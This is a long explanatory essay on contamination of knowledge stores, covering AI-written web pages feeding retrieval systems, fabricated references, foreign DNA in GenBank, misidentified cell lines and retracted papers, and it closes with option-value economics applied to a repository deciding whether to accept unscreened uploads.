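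The researchers began with web pages that ChatGPT or Google's AI summaries had cited when answering a question. In each round, a model answered the question ten times using the available pages. It then expanded one or more of those answers into an online article, which the researchers added to the pages for the next round. They counted a question as collapsed when all ten answers named the same things or, for more open questions, when the two answers in every sampled pair were paraphrases of each other.

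Of 1,528 simulations, 79.6 percent ended in collapse. About three quarters still collapsed in the most realistic version, where the original pages remained available and a search tool selected which passages the model saw. Not all of this collapse developed during the simulations, because in some sets of questions up to about 30 percent had uniform answers from the start.

One question was about the best streamers on Twitch, a video site. At first, some streamers appeared in only two of the ten answers. After five rounds, every streamer appeared in all ten answers or in none. In nine runs of the simulation, different streamers remained each time, so the final agreement reflected chance as well as merit.

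The models cited articles based on their own answers 38.9 percent of the time, compared with 9.4 percent for other AI-written pages and 7.4 percent for human-written ones. Their own articles also got better marks for answering the question directly, but even among pages with top marks, the models cited their own 38.2 percent of the time and others 13.3 percent. This suggests that a model's own text is more of a problem here than AI text in general.

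Druck and Smith acknowledge that they have not shown RAG collapse happening in practice. Their simulations included no new human-written pages, which would slow the narrowing. In June 2026 a detector classified 42.7 percent of the pages ChatGPT cited for their questions as AI-generated, but Druck and Smith could not tell how many of these pages came from ChatGPT's own answers.

Yu, Kim and Kim (2026) studied the search step in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*. When 67 percent of the pages in a collection were AI-generated, over 80 percent of the search results were AI-generated, but answer accuracy stayed stable. The search method mattered more when pages were deliberately harmful. A standard keyword method let through about 19 percent of the harmful content, and methods that used language models to rank pages let through less.

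Both experiments point to a loss of variety and independence more than a loss of accuracy. This can still mislead readers, who may count five pages that agree as five sources when all five come from one chatbot answer.

### When people stop looking things up

People can look for what the chatbot leaves out. In *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse*, Peterson (2024) asks whether they would. The model represents everything there is to know as a bell-shaped curve, with common ideas in the middle and rare ones in the tails. In each round, 25 people choose whether to pay for a sample from the whole curve, buy a cheaper AI sample from the middle, or do nothing. Public knowledge is a curve estimated from the latest 100 samples. People earn more when their sample brings public knowledge closer to the truth, and they gradually learn which kind of sample pays better.

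Peterson measures the gap between public knowledge and the truth on a scale from 0 to 1. After nine generations, the gap was 0.09 when AI samples cost as much as full ones, 0.22 when they were 20 percent cheaper, and 0.40 when they were half price. It was smaller when people learned faster what each kind of sample was worth.

These figures depend heavily on two assumptions. The first is that AI samples leave out everything more than 0.75 standard deviations from the centre, which is over two fifths of a normal distribution. When Peterson moved the cut-off to two standard deviations, cheap AI did very little harm. A chatbot that can discuss an obscure subject when asked may be closer to this wider cut-off. The second assumption is that every ten rounds a new generation treats existing public knowledge as all there is and samples only within that range. Without this turnover, the tails of public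 knowledge get thinner but the loss does not keep growing.

In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu and colleagues (2026) raise a similar worry based on how people produce knowledge. Their model assumes that people who work something out for themselves also add a little to shared knowledge. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) gives the example of a doctor whose work on a difficult diagnosis helps the patient and also adds slightly to medical understanding. People who rely on AI advice instead may not make this contribution. Shared knowledge then declines, and the AI's advice gets worse because it draws on that knowledge.

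*Cognitive Commons* stresses that this leads to collapse only if people cut their effort sharply once AI meets their immediate needs. The fall in activity on Stack Overflow after ChatGPT's release suggests that some do, though it doesn't show that programmers learned less overall. Acemoglu and colleagues also find that better ways of pooling what people learn make collapse less likely.

In Le's account, the decline eventually stops. People ask the model as long as that is more worthwhile than finding out for themselves. Suppose the effort of finding out cancels a tenth of the value of a right answer. Asking and finding out are then equally worthwhile when the model is right 90 percent of the time. If it becomes less reliable than that, more people do their own research, and the decline stops only because their research supplies the model with fresh knowledge.

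### Persistent or self-sustaining

A simple model, with numbers invented for illustration, shows when copying makes contamination self-sustaining. Suppose that 100 bad records enter a store from outside each year. People and software also make five copies for every 100 bad records already there, and editors remove 15 of every 100. If the store holds *S* bad records this year, next year it will hold

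*S* + 100 + 0.05*S* − 0.15*S*.

The stock stops changing when *S* reaches 1,000. At that point, 100 records arrive from outside each year, copying adds another 50, and editors remove 150. If records stop arriving from outside, the stock falls by a tenth each year and halves in about 6.6 years. If they keep arriving but editors remove only 5 percent of the stock a year, removals only offset copying, and the stock grows by 100 a year without limit.

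| Share removed each year | With 100 new records a year, the stock | If no new records arrive, the stock |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | settles at 1,000 | halves in 6.6 years |
| 10% | settles at 2,000 | halves in 13.5 years |
| 6% | settles at 10,000 | halves in 69 years |
| 5% | grows without limit | stays the same |
| 3% | grows without limit | doubles in 35 years |

Contamination is persistent if removal is faster than copying, so that the stock shrinks once new records stop arriving. It is self-sustaining if copying is at least as fast as removal. When the two rates are close, the difference can matter little to users. At 6 percent the contamination is only persistent, but half of it would take 69 years to disappear. Few people would wait that long, so it is irreversible in practice.

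The training experiments look more like the persistent case. In Le's experiments, the loss settled at a level that depended on the supply of fresh text. Druck and Smith's search simulations are self-sustaining by design because they keep adding copies and never remove any. Whether the real web behaves this way depends on how well search companies filter out such pages.

Nobody has measured the rate at which fabricated references are copied. The invented paper with 43 citations attracted attention because it was unusual, and most fabricated references may never be cited again. Removal also seems slow, since publishers had acted on few of the affected papers in the *Lancet* audit. When both rates are low, a small change in either can determine whether the contamination sustains itself.

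The illustration also keeps the rates fixed, but real rates may change with the size of the stock. If citation-only entries make fabricated references harder to detect, as Zhao and colleagues fear, removal will slow down as bad records build up. Contamination could then go from persistent to self-sustaining even if the number of new fabrications did not rise. Publicity could speed up removal by getting more editors to check for bad records. Screening new papers lets fewer bad records in, but once copying outpaces removal, even perfect screening would not make the stock shrink.

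## Can a contaminated store be cleaned?

Scientists were trying to clean contaminated stores long before ChatGPT, so there is some evidence of how fast people can remove bad records. They have removed foreign DNA from genome databases, traced papers that used misidentified cells, and retracted thousands of unsound papers. Language models caused almost none of that contamination, and much of it was accidental. But people knew about these problems for years and had ways to detect them, so the results are probably a fair guide to what a clean-up can achieve under good conditions.

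### Foreign DNA in GenBank

A tissue sample often contains DNA from other organisms, such as gut bacteria, parasites or the person who handled it. Sequencing machines read that DNA too, and some of it ends up in GenBank under the wrong species' name. In *Terminating contamination*, Steinegger and Salzberg (2020) compared all of GenBank's sequences with one another to find this contamination. Their program, Conterminator, searched for stretches of at least 100 DNA letters that were at least 90 percent identical in organisms from different kingdoms, such as a bacterium and a bird. Organisms so distantly related should share almost no DNA that similar. If a short piece of one genome matched a long piece of another, the program flagged the short one, because contaminating DNA tends to come in fragments.

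The search took 12 days on a single computer and flagged 2,161,746 sequences, or about one entry in 185. It also flagged 114,035 sequences in RefSeq, a more selective collection also run by the National Center for Biotechnology Information (NCBI), an American government agency. Even the reference genome of *C. elegans*, a worm that biologists have studied for decades, contained about 4,000 letters of DNA from the bacterium *E. coli*.

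The most contaminated genome in RefSeq was the turkey's, with 6,698 suspect pieces. Steinegger and Salzberg told the scientists who had assembled the genome, and they removed all the suspect pieces, plus 39,413 other pieces shorter than 300 letters. Some of the short pieces were presumably real turkey DNA, but pieces of that length are rarely much use.

NCBI staff followed this up with a more sensitive program, FCS-GX. Astashyn, Tvedte and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid and sensitive detection of genome contamination at scale with FCS-GX*, screened nearly 1.6 million genomes in GenBank and found 36.8 billion letters of suspected contamination, or 0.16 percent of the total. Half of it was in 161 genomes. Some contaminants were unexpected, such as maize DNA from the cornstarch that laboratories had used as an absorbent when shipping samples. The contaminated share had stayed about the same since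 2017, although detection tools had improved.

In RefSeq, NCBI could act on the results itself. It removed 79,593 sequences from 124 genomes of animals, plants and other complex organisms, and dropped 1,284 genomes of bacteria and similar microbes. By 2023, contamination had fallen from its 2020 peak by 90 percent in the complex organisms and 53 percent in the microbes. About 265 million suspect letters remained, roughly 0.01 percent of the collection.

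GenBank is an archive, and NCBI needs a submitter's permission to change or remove a sequence there. It cleaned 100 GenBank genomes and attached warnings to 409 of the worst. RefSeq was always cleaner because of its stricter entry rules, but the need for permission clearly slowed the work in GenBank. In May 2023 NCBI began using FCS-GX to screen new submissions, which should reduce the amount of new contamination.

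DNA databases are unusually easy to clean because a sequence contains evidence of its own origin. Bacterial DNA mislabelled "turkey" can still be recognised as bacterial, but nothing in an invented title reveals who invented it. Even with DNA, the records used for comparison may be wrong. The program Conterminator flagged 22,013 sequences in a mouse genome from 2009 because they matched contaminated records, including a supposed plant sequence that contained mouse DNA. Deleting everything it flagged would have removed real mouse DNA from the genome.

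Cleaning GenBank also doesn't clean the databases that copied from it. Steinegger and Salzberg found 14,148 suspect proteins in NCBI's main protein collection, and 7,359 of them were also in UniProt, a separate database. Specialists sometimes build their own clean copy. *ParaRef* screened 831 published parasite genomes with both programs and compiled a decontaminated set for other researchers to use.

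### Papers about the wrong cells

Much cancer research uses cell lines, which are populations of cells that keep dividing in the laboratory. If a few cells of a fast-growing line get into another line's dish, they can replace the original cells. The most common contaminant is HeLa, which came from the cervical tumour of an American patient, Henrietta Lacks, in 1951. In 1968 the geneticist Stanley Gartler reported that 19 supposedly separate human lines were HeLa.

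Horbach and Halffman (2017), in *The ghosts of HeLa*, tried to count the papers that had reported on the wrong cells. They took 451 misidentified cell lines with no known surviving authentic stock and searched for papers that cited a line's original description or named the line in the title, abstract or keywords. They found 32,755 papers, which other papers had cited about half a million times. Up to a tenth of these may be false hits, but the search also missed the many papers that name their cells only in the main text.

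More than half of the papers had appeared since 2000, and the yearly number did not fall after 2001, when a reliable DNA test for human cell lines came into use. The prostate cancer line ALVA-31 turned out in 2001 to be identical to another prostate cancer line. Twenty later papers used it, and only two articles mentioned the mistake. In one study, researchers repeated their ALVA-31 experiments in the other line to rule out effects peculiar to one type of cell, but both lines were the same cells.

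Horbach and Halffman proposed that journals put a short notice beside each of these papers saying what the cells really were, rather than retract them all, because results from mislabelled cells may still be valid for the cells they came from. Notices would also be far cheaper than repeating the research. *Cell line authentication* (Souren, Fusenig and colleagues, 2022) cites an estimate that researchers spent roughly $990 million on 9,894 papers that used either of two HeLa-contaminated lines. That is about $100,000 a paper, so repeating all 32,755 studies at the same price would cost around $3.3 billion.

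Few journals have added such notices. *Cell line authentication* (Ralston and Haskayne, 2026) states that retractions are also rare. The usual response is to report the misidentification in a new paper, which readers of the old one may never see.

The *International Journal of Cancer* has required proof of identity for human cell lines since 2010. Souren and colleagues followed 63 manuscripts that the journal rejected or sent back between 2018 and 2020, mostly because of serious problems with their cells. The journal had told all the authors what was wrong. Fifty of the manuscripts later appeared in other journals, and 45 of those still included the data from misidentified lines. In five cases the authors had given the line a different name. The journal's editors had earlier asked other leading journals and funders to join them in adopting the rule, but they declined.

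The official register listed 576 misidentified cell lines in June 2021. The February 2026 version lists 608, of which 560 have no known authentic stock (Weiskirchen, 2026, *ICLAC Has Released Version 14 of Its Misidentified Cell Line Register*). The increase may only reflect more testing. *Nasopharyngeal Carcinoma Cell Lines* describes a more worrying trend in research on a cancer of the upper throat, where the number of papers using HeLa-contaminated lines, and of citations to those papers, kept rising after the official warning.

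Ralston and Haskayne, who work for companies that sell identity tests, examined 1,328 human cell lines sent in by customers. They found that 4.7 percent were misidentified in 2024 and 2.4 percent in 2025. The drop is weak evidence of progress, because two years is a short period and laboratories that pay for testing are probably more careful than most. None of these misidentified lines was on the register, so laboratories are probably still making new mistakes while the old ones remain in the literature.

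### Retracted papers

When a journal retracts a paper, it normally leaves the text online and adds a notice. Horbach and Halffman wanted this kind of label for cell lines, so the history of retraction is a good test of how well labels work.

The evidence from retracted papers is discouraging. *Continued use of retracted papers* (Hsiao and Schneider, 2022) examined 13,252 passages in biomedical articles that cited a retracted paper after the year of its retraction. Only 722, or 5.4 percent, acknowledged the retraction. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (Gracia, 2026) found that 53 percent of a random sample of 397 retracted papers had been cited a year or more after retraction. OpenAlex had marked 392 of the 397 as retracted, so the information was freely available in nearly every case.

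The 53 percent figure overstates the problem for most individual papers. The median paper in Gracia's sample had one late citation, and one paper had 637 of the 2,210. Hsiao and Schneider found that old retracted papers eventually stop being cited. *Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions?* (2026) cites evidence that highly cited papers lose more of their citations after retraction, and losing citations does the most good for those papers.

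In medicine, a retracted trial can affect treatment through systematic reviews, which combine the results of many trials. *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2025) identified 847 reviews that had included data from retracted trials and repeated 3,902 of their calculations without those trials. The treatment's estimated effect changed direction in 8.4 percent of the calculations, and 16.0 percent gained or lost statistical significance. Most results kept both their direction and their statistical significance, but 68 reviews with distorted conclusions had been used in 157 guideline documents.

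Xu and colleagues' work also shows that reviews can be repaired. The sound trials are still there, and anyone with the data can leave out the bad ones and recalculate. This is laborious, though, and the team needed 60 trained student volunteers to extract the figures. According to *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine*, authors corrected only 5 percent of their systematic reviews after a retraction.

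Telling people about an error often isn't enough to get it corrected. *Quantifying the Dynamics of Harm Caused by Retracted Research* (2025) mentions a project that contacted the researchers who wrote 88 articles citing retracted papers. It got 44 replies, and 11 authors took corrective action. *The Challenges of Scientific Publishing* cites an analysis of more than 17,000 publications that readers had criticised on PubPeer, a site for comments on scientific papers. Only 21.5 percent had been corrected. Some of the criticism may have been mistaken. Fabricated references are much easier to verify, but publishers have been just as slow to deal with those in the *Lancet* audit.

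### Low-background steel

People who worry about AI text often compare human writing from before 2022 to low-background steel. Steelmakers blow air or oxygen through molten iron, so after the first nuclear explosions in 1945, traces of radioactive fallout in the air got into new steel. The amounts were harmless to people but could spoil the readings of very sensitive radiation detectors, so detector makers looked for older steel, including plates from German warships that had sunk at Scapa Flow in Scotland in 1919.

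New steel is now clean enough for nearly every purpose, although in the 1950s its contamination by nuclear fallout in the air used to make it could easily have seemed permanent. Only a few exceptionally sensitive experiments still need special material. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed in 1963 to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, and China carried out the last atmospheric test by any country in 1980. The fallout settled and decayed. Cobalt-60, one of the main contaminants of steel, loses half its radioactivity every 5.3 years, so only about a thousandth is left after 53 years.

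So the comparison is a poor argument for permanence. Contamination that looked permanent went away once governments stopped adding to it, and nobody had to clean the air. In the stock model from the previous section, radioactive decay is equivalent to removing 12 percent of the bad records every year without any work by editors.

Text does not decay, so an invented reference from 2025 will be just as readable in 2078 unless somebody removes it. Its influence may fade as people stop reading old papers, much as citations of old retracted papers do, but databases will still count it, and software that reads papers in bulk will process it whether or not people still read it. An invented reference can also spread to new papers when people copy it, whereas old steel couldn't contaminate the air. A radiation detector can measure the fallout in a piece of steel directly, but no instrument can do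 the same for AI text.

Old text has one advantage over steel from sunken warships. The supply of steel shrinks as instrument makers use it, but a collection of text can serve any number of users as long as someone keeps a copy.

### What old copies can restore

The programmer John Graham-Cumming took up the comparison in 2023 with a website, named after the steel, that lists collections made before AI text spread. They include a copy of Wikipedia from August 2022, an archive of computer code that GitHub stored in an Arctic mine in 2020, and Wordfreq. Collections like these are clean baselines for almost any question about how people wrote before chatbots.

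Copies saved before the contamination cannot supply clean records of later events. An encyclopedia restored from a 2022 copy would have no coverage of the elections, discoveries and deaths of the next four years. If its editors brought those articles over from the current version, they would first have to check them for contamination, which is the work that restoring the old copy was meant to avoid.

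Old copies also preserve errors that people have since corrected. Gracia looked at 2,082 mistakes in European Union laws that the EU had fixed with official corrections, and found 1,989 of them still present in a large collection of legal texts used to train language models. For example, the French version of a directive on drivers' working hours originally required employers to keep records for at least one year, which the EU corrected to two. Gracia also estimated that a collection of scientific papers for training models contained about 12,200 papers that journals had retracted before December 2022, and that 79 percent of them had no mention of the retraction anywhere in the collection. An AI model did most of the classifying, with very little human checking, so the exact figures are uncertain. But the problem doesn't depend on them, because a copy made before a correction cannot contain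 it.

### What timestamps can prove

A collection is useful as a baseline only if people can trust its date. One way to establish the date is to compute a file's hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one character, and record it in a public ledger such as Bitcoin's, whose old entries are practically impossible to rewrite. Anyone who later has the file can recompute the hash and confirm that the file existed by the time of the entry.

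Gracia tried to use ledger timestamps to prove that the plans for the study were older than its results, and succeeded for four steps of the study. For three others, the ledger entry came 5 to 22 minutes after the first results, so the only evidence of the right order is Gracia's own logs. A timestamp can prove that a file existed by a certain date, but not how much older the file is, who wrote it or whether it is true, so a fabricated paper can have a valid timestamp.

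Timestamps can make later clean-ups easier, but they restore nothing by themselves, and nobody can go back and add one for 2021. Registration times exposed the backdated papers on Zenodo because uploaders could not change them. If a web archive recorded hashes of everything it holds today, historians in 2040 could confirm that nobody had altered the files since, though they still would not know which pages a model had written.

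### Automatic reference checking

Reference checkers look up each cited work in databases of publications. Abbonato (2026), in *CheckIfExist*, describes a free tool that searches Crossref first, then tries Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex if it finds no good match. It needs several databases because none is complete, and Crossref in particular may lack preprints, regional journals and older works. To compare two titles, the tool counts the single-character changes needed to turn one into the other and calculates

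similarity = 1 − (number of changes ÷ length of the longer title).

Two 50-character titles that differ by five changes score 0.9. The tool also compares authors, journals and years, and lowers the score when these don't match.

A checker can often supply the correct details for a garbled reference to a real work, and so repair the reference completely. If the work never existed, the checker can only report that it found nothing, and someone then has to decide whether the claim has any other support. These checkers also accept a reference to a real paper that does not support the claim.

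Such checks can also flag real references as fabricated. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) used a similar method on references produced by ten language models. When another model with web access rechecked 75 references that the method had classed as fabricated, 8 turned out to be real. That error rate is tolerable for references straight from a chatbot, since between 11 and 57 percent of them failed the check, depending on the model. Fabricated references are far rarer in published papers, so false alarms would make up a much larger share of the flags there.

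### Why rare errors are expensive to remove

Suppose a store holds a million records, of which 1 percent are bad. A checker catches 90 percent of the bad records and wrongly flags 1 percent of the good ones. If the staff delete everything it flags, they remove 9,000 bad records and 9,900 good ones, even though this checker makes only half as many false alarms as the one in the earlier example.

The store does get cleaner: only 1,000 of the remaining 981,100 records, or about 0.1 percent, are bad. A company collecting training data might accept losing 1 percent of its good pages, but a library or a citation database can't, because any record it deletes may be the one somebody needs.

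People could review the flagged records before deleting them. At ten minutes each, 18,900 records would take 3,150 hours, or roughly a year and a half of one person's work. Labelling doubtful records instead of deleting them would avoid losing good ones, but many users would probably overlook the labels, as they do retraction notices. The best solution is a more accurate checker. In NCBI's tests, FCS-GX wrongly flagged fewer than 0.02 percent of sound sequences. At that rate, the staff would lose at most 198 good records, which helps explain why NCBI can safely automate so much of the work.

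### AI-text detectors

Deleting the pages that an AI-text detector flags works much better on the open web, because AI text is so common there. Suppose models wrote or helped write 24 percent of a million pages, and a detector catches 90 percent of those and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. Deleting the flagged pages removes 216,000 pages with AI text and only 7,600 without any. The share with AI text falls from 24 percent to about 3 percent.

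For a linguist, though, the remaining pages are not a fair sample of human writing. Detectors tend to flag human writers whose prose is predictable or who mix languages, so deleting the flagged pages changes which human writers are in the sample. Detectors also tend to miss the AI text that sounds most human. New models may write in ways that an older detector wasn't trained to recognize, so the 90 percent may not last.

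Detectors are better at estimating how much AI text a collection contains than at classifying a particular page. They also don't measure whether a page is accurate. An encyclopedia that deleted everything a detector flagged would lose accurate articles that someone had polished with a chatbot and keep inaccurate ones that people had written unaided.

### AI systems that look for errors

Language models can also read papers for mistakes, and are well suited to finding errors that are visible within the paper. For example, a 2024 study of flame retardants in black plastic kitchen utensils gave 7,000 times 60 as 42,000 instead of 420,000, which made the exposure look ten times closer to the safety limit than it was. The case led volunteers to start the Black Spatula Project, which uses language models to search for similar errors.

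Other errors leave no trace in the text. A model cannot determine from a well-written paper whether the cells studied were liver cells, or whether a trial took place, unless the data contain signs of a problem.

Gracia's study includes a small test of this. Five language models were given 59 passages of EU law, each in its original and its corrected version, and had to say which was correct. They chose the corrected version 53 percent of the time, which is about chance. When each version carried its date and a label saying whether it was the original or the correction, the four larger models were right at least 99 percent of the time. All five were well behind the best models of late 2026, and a stronger model with web access could look up the correction. But it would be relying on the EU's published record, and without that record "one year" and "two years" would look equally plausible to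 anybody.

This suggests that AI can do more to spread existing corrections than to supply missing facts. A system could check every new manuscript against the lists of retracted papers and misidentified cell lines, or rerun each review that includes a retracted trial, as Xu and colleagues did. That would remove much of the labour that has held these clean-ups back. Editors would still have to approve the corrections, and their handling of PubPeer reports suggests that many would be slow to do so.

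### Which cases can be restored

The table sorts the main cases by how hard they are to restore. Those in the middle group are technically repairable but irreversible in practice as long as nobody is willing to do the work.

| How restorable | Case | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Readily restored | Recent vandalism of a Wikipedia article | The revision history contains the last sound version |
| Readily restored | Most foreign DNA in RefSeq | NCBI can recognise it and does not need permission to remove it |
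| Readily restored | A garbled reference in a manuscript, with a real work behind it | Software can find the work and correct the details |
| Restorable at high cost | Foreign DNA in GenBank | NCBI needs each submitter's permission |
| Restorable at high cost | Papers on misidentified cell lines | Journals would have to add notices to tens of thousands of papers |
| Restorable at high cost | Reviews and guidelines that rely on retracted trials | Somebody has to recalculate each review and then revise the guidelines |
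| Restorable at high cost | Invented references spread over many journals | Each journal has to issue its own corrections |
| Restorable at high cost | A small-language encyclopedia that never had sound articles | Fluent speakers have to write them |
| Not restorable by any known method | The original cells of 560 misidentified lines | No authentic stock is known |
| Not restorable by any known method | The full record of which web pages since 2022 people wrote unaided | Nobody recorded it at the time, and detectors can only estimate it |
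| Not restorable by any known method | Clean copies of pages that changed before anyone saved them | No earlier version survives |
| Not restorable by any known method | Permanent injuries from treatment based on a false trial | Correcting the record does not heal the patient |

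## Does uncertainty give a reason to pay extra to avoid irreversible harm?

Nobody yet knows how much harm most of the hard-to-reverse contamination will do. Invented references, for example, may sit mostly unread in old papers, or people and software may copy them faster than editors can remove them. Since the 1970s, economists have argued that when harm is uncertain and hard to reverse, people have a reason to hold back that an ordinary comparison of expected costs and benefits leaves out.

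The argument comes from Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). As Sunstein retells it, officials must decide whether to keep a virgin redwood forest for wilderness recreation or open it to clear-cut logging before they know how the costs and benefits will turn out. They can still log the forest next year if they keep it this year, but once it is logged they cannot get it back, whatever they learn. Arrow and Fisher concluded that officials should reduce their estimate of the expected benefits of logging to reflect "the loss of options it entails". Claude Henry published a similar argument the same year.

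Officials should still log now if the timber is valuable enough to outweigh the markdown.

### The two-period model

Michael Hanemann later simplified the argument, and Fisher and Hanemann (1989) explain his version in *Option Value*. There are two periods, now and later. Officials either preserve the forest now (*d* = 0) or develop it (*d* = 1). They know this period's benefit, *B*₁(*d*). Next period's benefit also depends on θ, which they don't know yet. For example, θ might be whether a plant in the forest contains a useful drug. Next period's benefit is *B*₂(0, θ) if they still have the forest in that period and *B*₂(1, θ) if they have developed it.

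Developing now settles both periods, so its expected value is

*B*₁(1) + E[*B*₂(1, θ)],

where E stands for the average over the possible values of θ, weighted by their probabilities. Preserving the forest leaves a choice for later. If officials will know no more about θ by then, they will choose whatever is better on average, and preserving is worth

*B*₁(0) + max{E[*B*₂(0, θ)], E[*B*₂(1, θ)]}.

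If they will know θ, they can choose whatever is better in the actual case, and preserving is worth

*B*₁(0) + E[max{*B*₂(0, θ), *B*₂(1, θ)}].

Quasi-option value is how much more preserving is worth with learning than without it. It can't be negative, because officials who know θ can always make the choice they would have made without knowing it, and sometimes they can make a better one. When development looks better on average for the next period, officials should develop now only if the benefit of developing this period exceeds that of preserving by at least the quasi-option value.

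In the model, benefits are proportional to the area developed, so the best choice is to develop all of the land or none of it. Hanemann's *Information and the concept of option value* (1989) notes that some conclusions need modifying when partial development is possible. Officials in the model learn equally fast whatever they do with the land, and they need not dislike risk.

Fisher and Hanemann applied the model to a wild relative of corn from Mexico's Sierra de Manantlán. The plant is perennial and immune to several major corn viruses, so breeders might use it to make corn cheaper to grow. Developing the land would have wiped it out. Using partly hypothetical figures, Fisher and Hanemann gave preservation a 25 percent chance of bringing any benefit. They put the expected future benefit at $0.763 billion for preservation and $3.111 billion for development, about four times as much. Quasi-option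 value was still $0.328 billion, so officials should develop the land at once only if doing so brought at least $0.328 billion more than preservation in the current period.

### A repository that may open to unscreened uploads

Suppose a repository screens every paper before accepting it, and its staff are considering whether to accept unscreened uploads. The figures are invented, in whatever unit the staff use to compare gains and losses. Opening now brings a gain of 2 this period because papers reach readers sooner. In the next period, openness has a 60 percent chance of bringing a gain of 10, because many good papers arrive, and a 40 percent chance of bringing a loss of 12, because fabricated papers arrive too, like the 1,655 on Zenodo. Assume for now that opening is permanent and nobody can undo the damage.

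Opening now is worth

2 + 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 12 = 3.2.

If the staff wait, they gain nothing this period. If they learn nothing in the meantime, they will open next period anyway, because openness is still worth 1.2 on average. On this reckoning, opening now is better by 2. But suppose that by next period they will know which outcome to expect, perhaps because another repository has tried it. They will then open only in the good case, and waiting is worth

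0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

The quasi-option value is 6 − 1.2 = 4.8, which is the expected damage that the staff avoid by knowing when not to open (0.4 × 12). This exceeds the 2 they give up by waiting, so they should wait.

The example supports a delay rather than a permanent ban, which would be worth nothing. *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in an OECD guide to cost-benefit analysis, similarly argues that waiting to decide whether to develop a forest is better than committing to preserve it forever, as long as development might turn out to be the better choice.

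On these figures, quasi-option value depends on all three conditions that Sunstein takes from Fisher (uncertainty, later learning and irreversibility). If the staff were certain of either outcome, they would have nothing to learn and the value would be zero. It is small when they are nearly certain, at 0.6 with a 5 percent chance of the bad outcome and 0.5 with a 95 percent chance. It peaks at about 5.5 when the chance is 45 percent, where staff who could learn nothing would find it hardest to decide. If no information will arrive, the value is zero however uncertain they are. And if they could undo the damage for free, they would have no reason to wait, because they could open now and close again if things went badly.

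### Other things called option value

Economists also use "option value" for an older idea. In 1964 Burton Weisbrod pointed out that people may pay to keep a park open even if they never visit it. Later economists defined this option value as the most someone would pay in advance for access, minus the average benefit they expect from it. If a historian would pay 12 a year for guaranteed access to an archive that brings an average benefit of 10, the option value is 2. It works like an insurance premium, so it depends on how people feel about risk, and it can be negative. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, stresses that quasi-option value instead comes from learning over time, doesn't require anyone to dislike risk and is never negative.

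Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck developed a more closely related idea in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). They compare an investment opportunity to a call option, which gives its holder the right to buy a share at a set price. Their option value is the best result an investor can get when free to wait and learn, minus the best result when the investor must decide now whether to invest or give up the opportunity.

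Fisher argued that this is equivalent to quasi-option value. However, *What's the Option?* (Traeger 2013) extends a later proof that the two differ. The repository shows how they differ.

| Quantity | What it compares | Repository |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-option value | Waiting with learning, and waiting without it | 6 − 1.2 = 4.8 |
| Simple option value | Waiting without learning, and never opening | 1.2 − 0 = 1.2 |
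| Dixit-Pindyck option value | The best choice if the staff can wait and learn, and the best choice if it is now or never | 6 − 3.2 = 2.8 |

Both methods lead to the same decision. Staff who use quasi-option value add it to the simple option value, which gives 6, and compare the total with the 3.2 from opening now. Staff who use the Dixit-Pindyck value, which is 2.8, only have to check whether it is above zero. If they would otherwise open now, 2.8 is also the most they should pay for a study that would settle the question by next period.

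The terms are easy to mix up when comparing published estimates. The OECD defines quasi-option value as how much more waiting is worth than the better of two alternatives, developing now or preserving forever. Under that definition, it would be 2.8 here.

### When staff can clean up the damage

Few stores are as unforgiving as this repository. Suppose that after a bad outcome the staff can close it to unscreened uploads and restore it at a cost of *k*, which includes money, labour and any sound records they wrongly remove. They will do so if *k* is less than the damage of 12. Opening now is then worth

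2 + 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × *k* = 8 − 0.4*k*.

Waiting is still worth 6. Opening now brings in an extra 2 but carries a 40 percent chance of needing a clean-up, so it is better than waiting whenever *k* is below 5.

Here, learning helps the staff even if they open, because they can clean up if the news is bad. It raises the value of waiting by 4.8 and the value of opening by 4.8 − 0.4*k*. The difference, 0.4*k*, is the irreversibility premium, because it is how much the prospect of learning strengthens the case for waiting. Fisher and Hanemann (1986), in *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*, calculate the correction for pollution control in the same way. They take the value of later information if officials act now and subtract its value if they don't.

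| Restoration cost | Opening now | Waiting | Irreversibility premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0 | 6.0 | 0 |
| 2 | 7.2 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 2.0 |
| 8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 3.2 |
| 12 or more | 3.2 | 6.0 | 4.8 |

Unrepaired damage is 12 in every row, but the premium ranges from 0 to 4.8. A fixed multiplier, such as counting all "irreversible" damage double, would therefore be wrong in most rows. To set the premium, the staff need to estimate the cost of restoration. Past clean-ups suggest that this cost can be low for foreign DNA in RefSeq and very high for papers that studied the wrong cells.

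Once *k* passes 12, the clean-up costs more than the damage, so nobody will do it even if it is technically easy. Fisher and Hanemann's 1986 paper distinguishes between whether a harm can be undone and whether undoing it is worth the money, using the example of a steel mill on the edge of a lake. Building the mill is physically reversible because its owners could later convert it into a bowling alley that doesn't pollute. But the decision depends on whether anyone expects that the conversion could ever be profitable.

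The staff can also change *k* themselves. Zhao and Zilberman (1999) show in *Irreversibility and Restoration in Natural Resource Development* that when restoration is possible but costly, developers choose how irreversible their project is. The repository's staff could likewise keep a dated snapshot and record which account uploaded each file. Suppose this costs 1 and lowers *k* from 12 to 2. Opening now and paying for this reversibility is then worth 7.2 − 1 = 6.2, slightly more than waiting.

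### Precaution can be irreversible too

Waiting may also cause irreversible losses. If a repository rejects a paper, its author may abandon it or post it on a personal site that later disappears. If a web archive skips a page because it might be AI-generated, or because the publisher blocks crawlers, the page may be gone by the time anyone changes the policy.

Suppose the repository permanently loses *c* of the 10 it would have gained in the good case if it waits. Waiting is then worth 6 − 0.6*c*. If *c* is 4, waiting is worth 3.6, barely more than opening now even if nobody can clean up the damage. If the staff can clean it up, opening now is better whenever *k* is below 11, up from 5 before.

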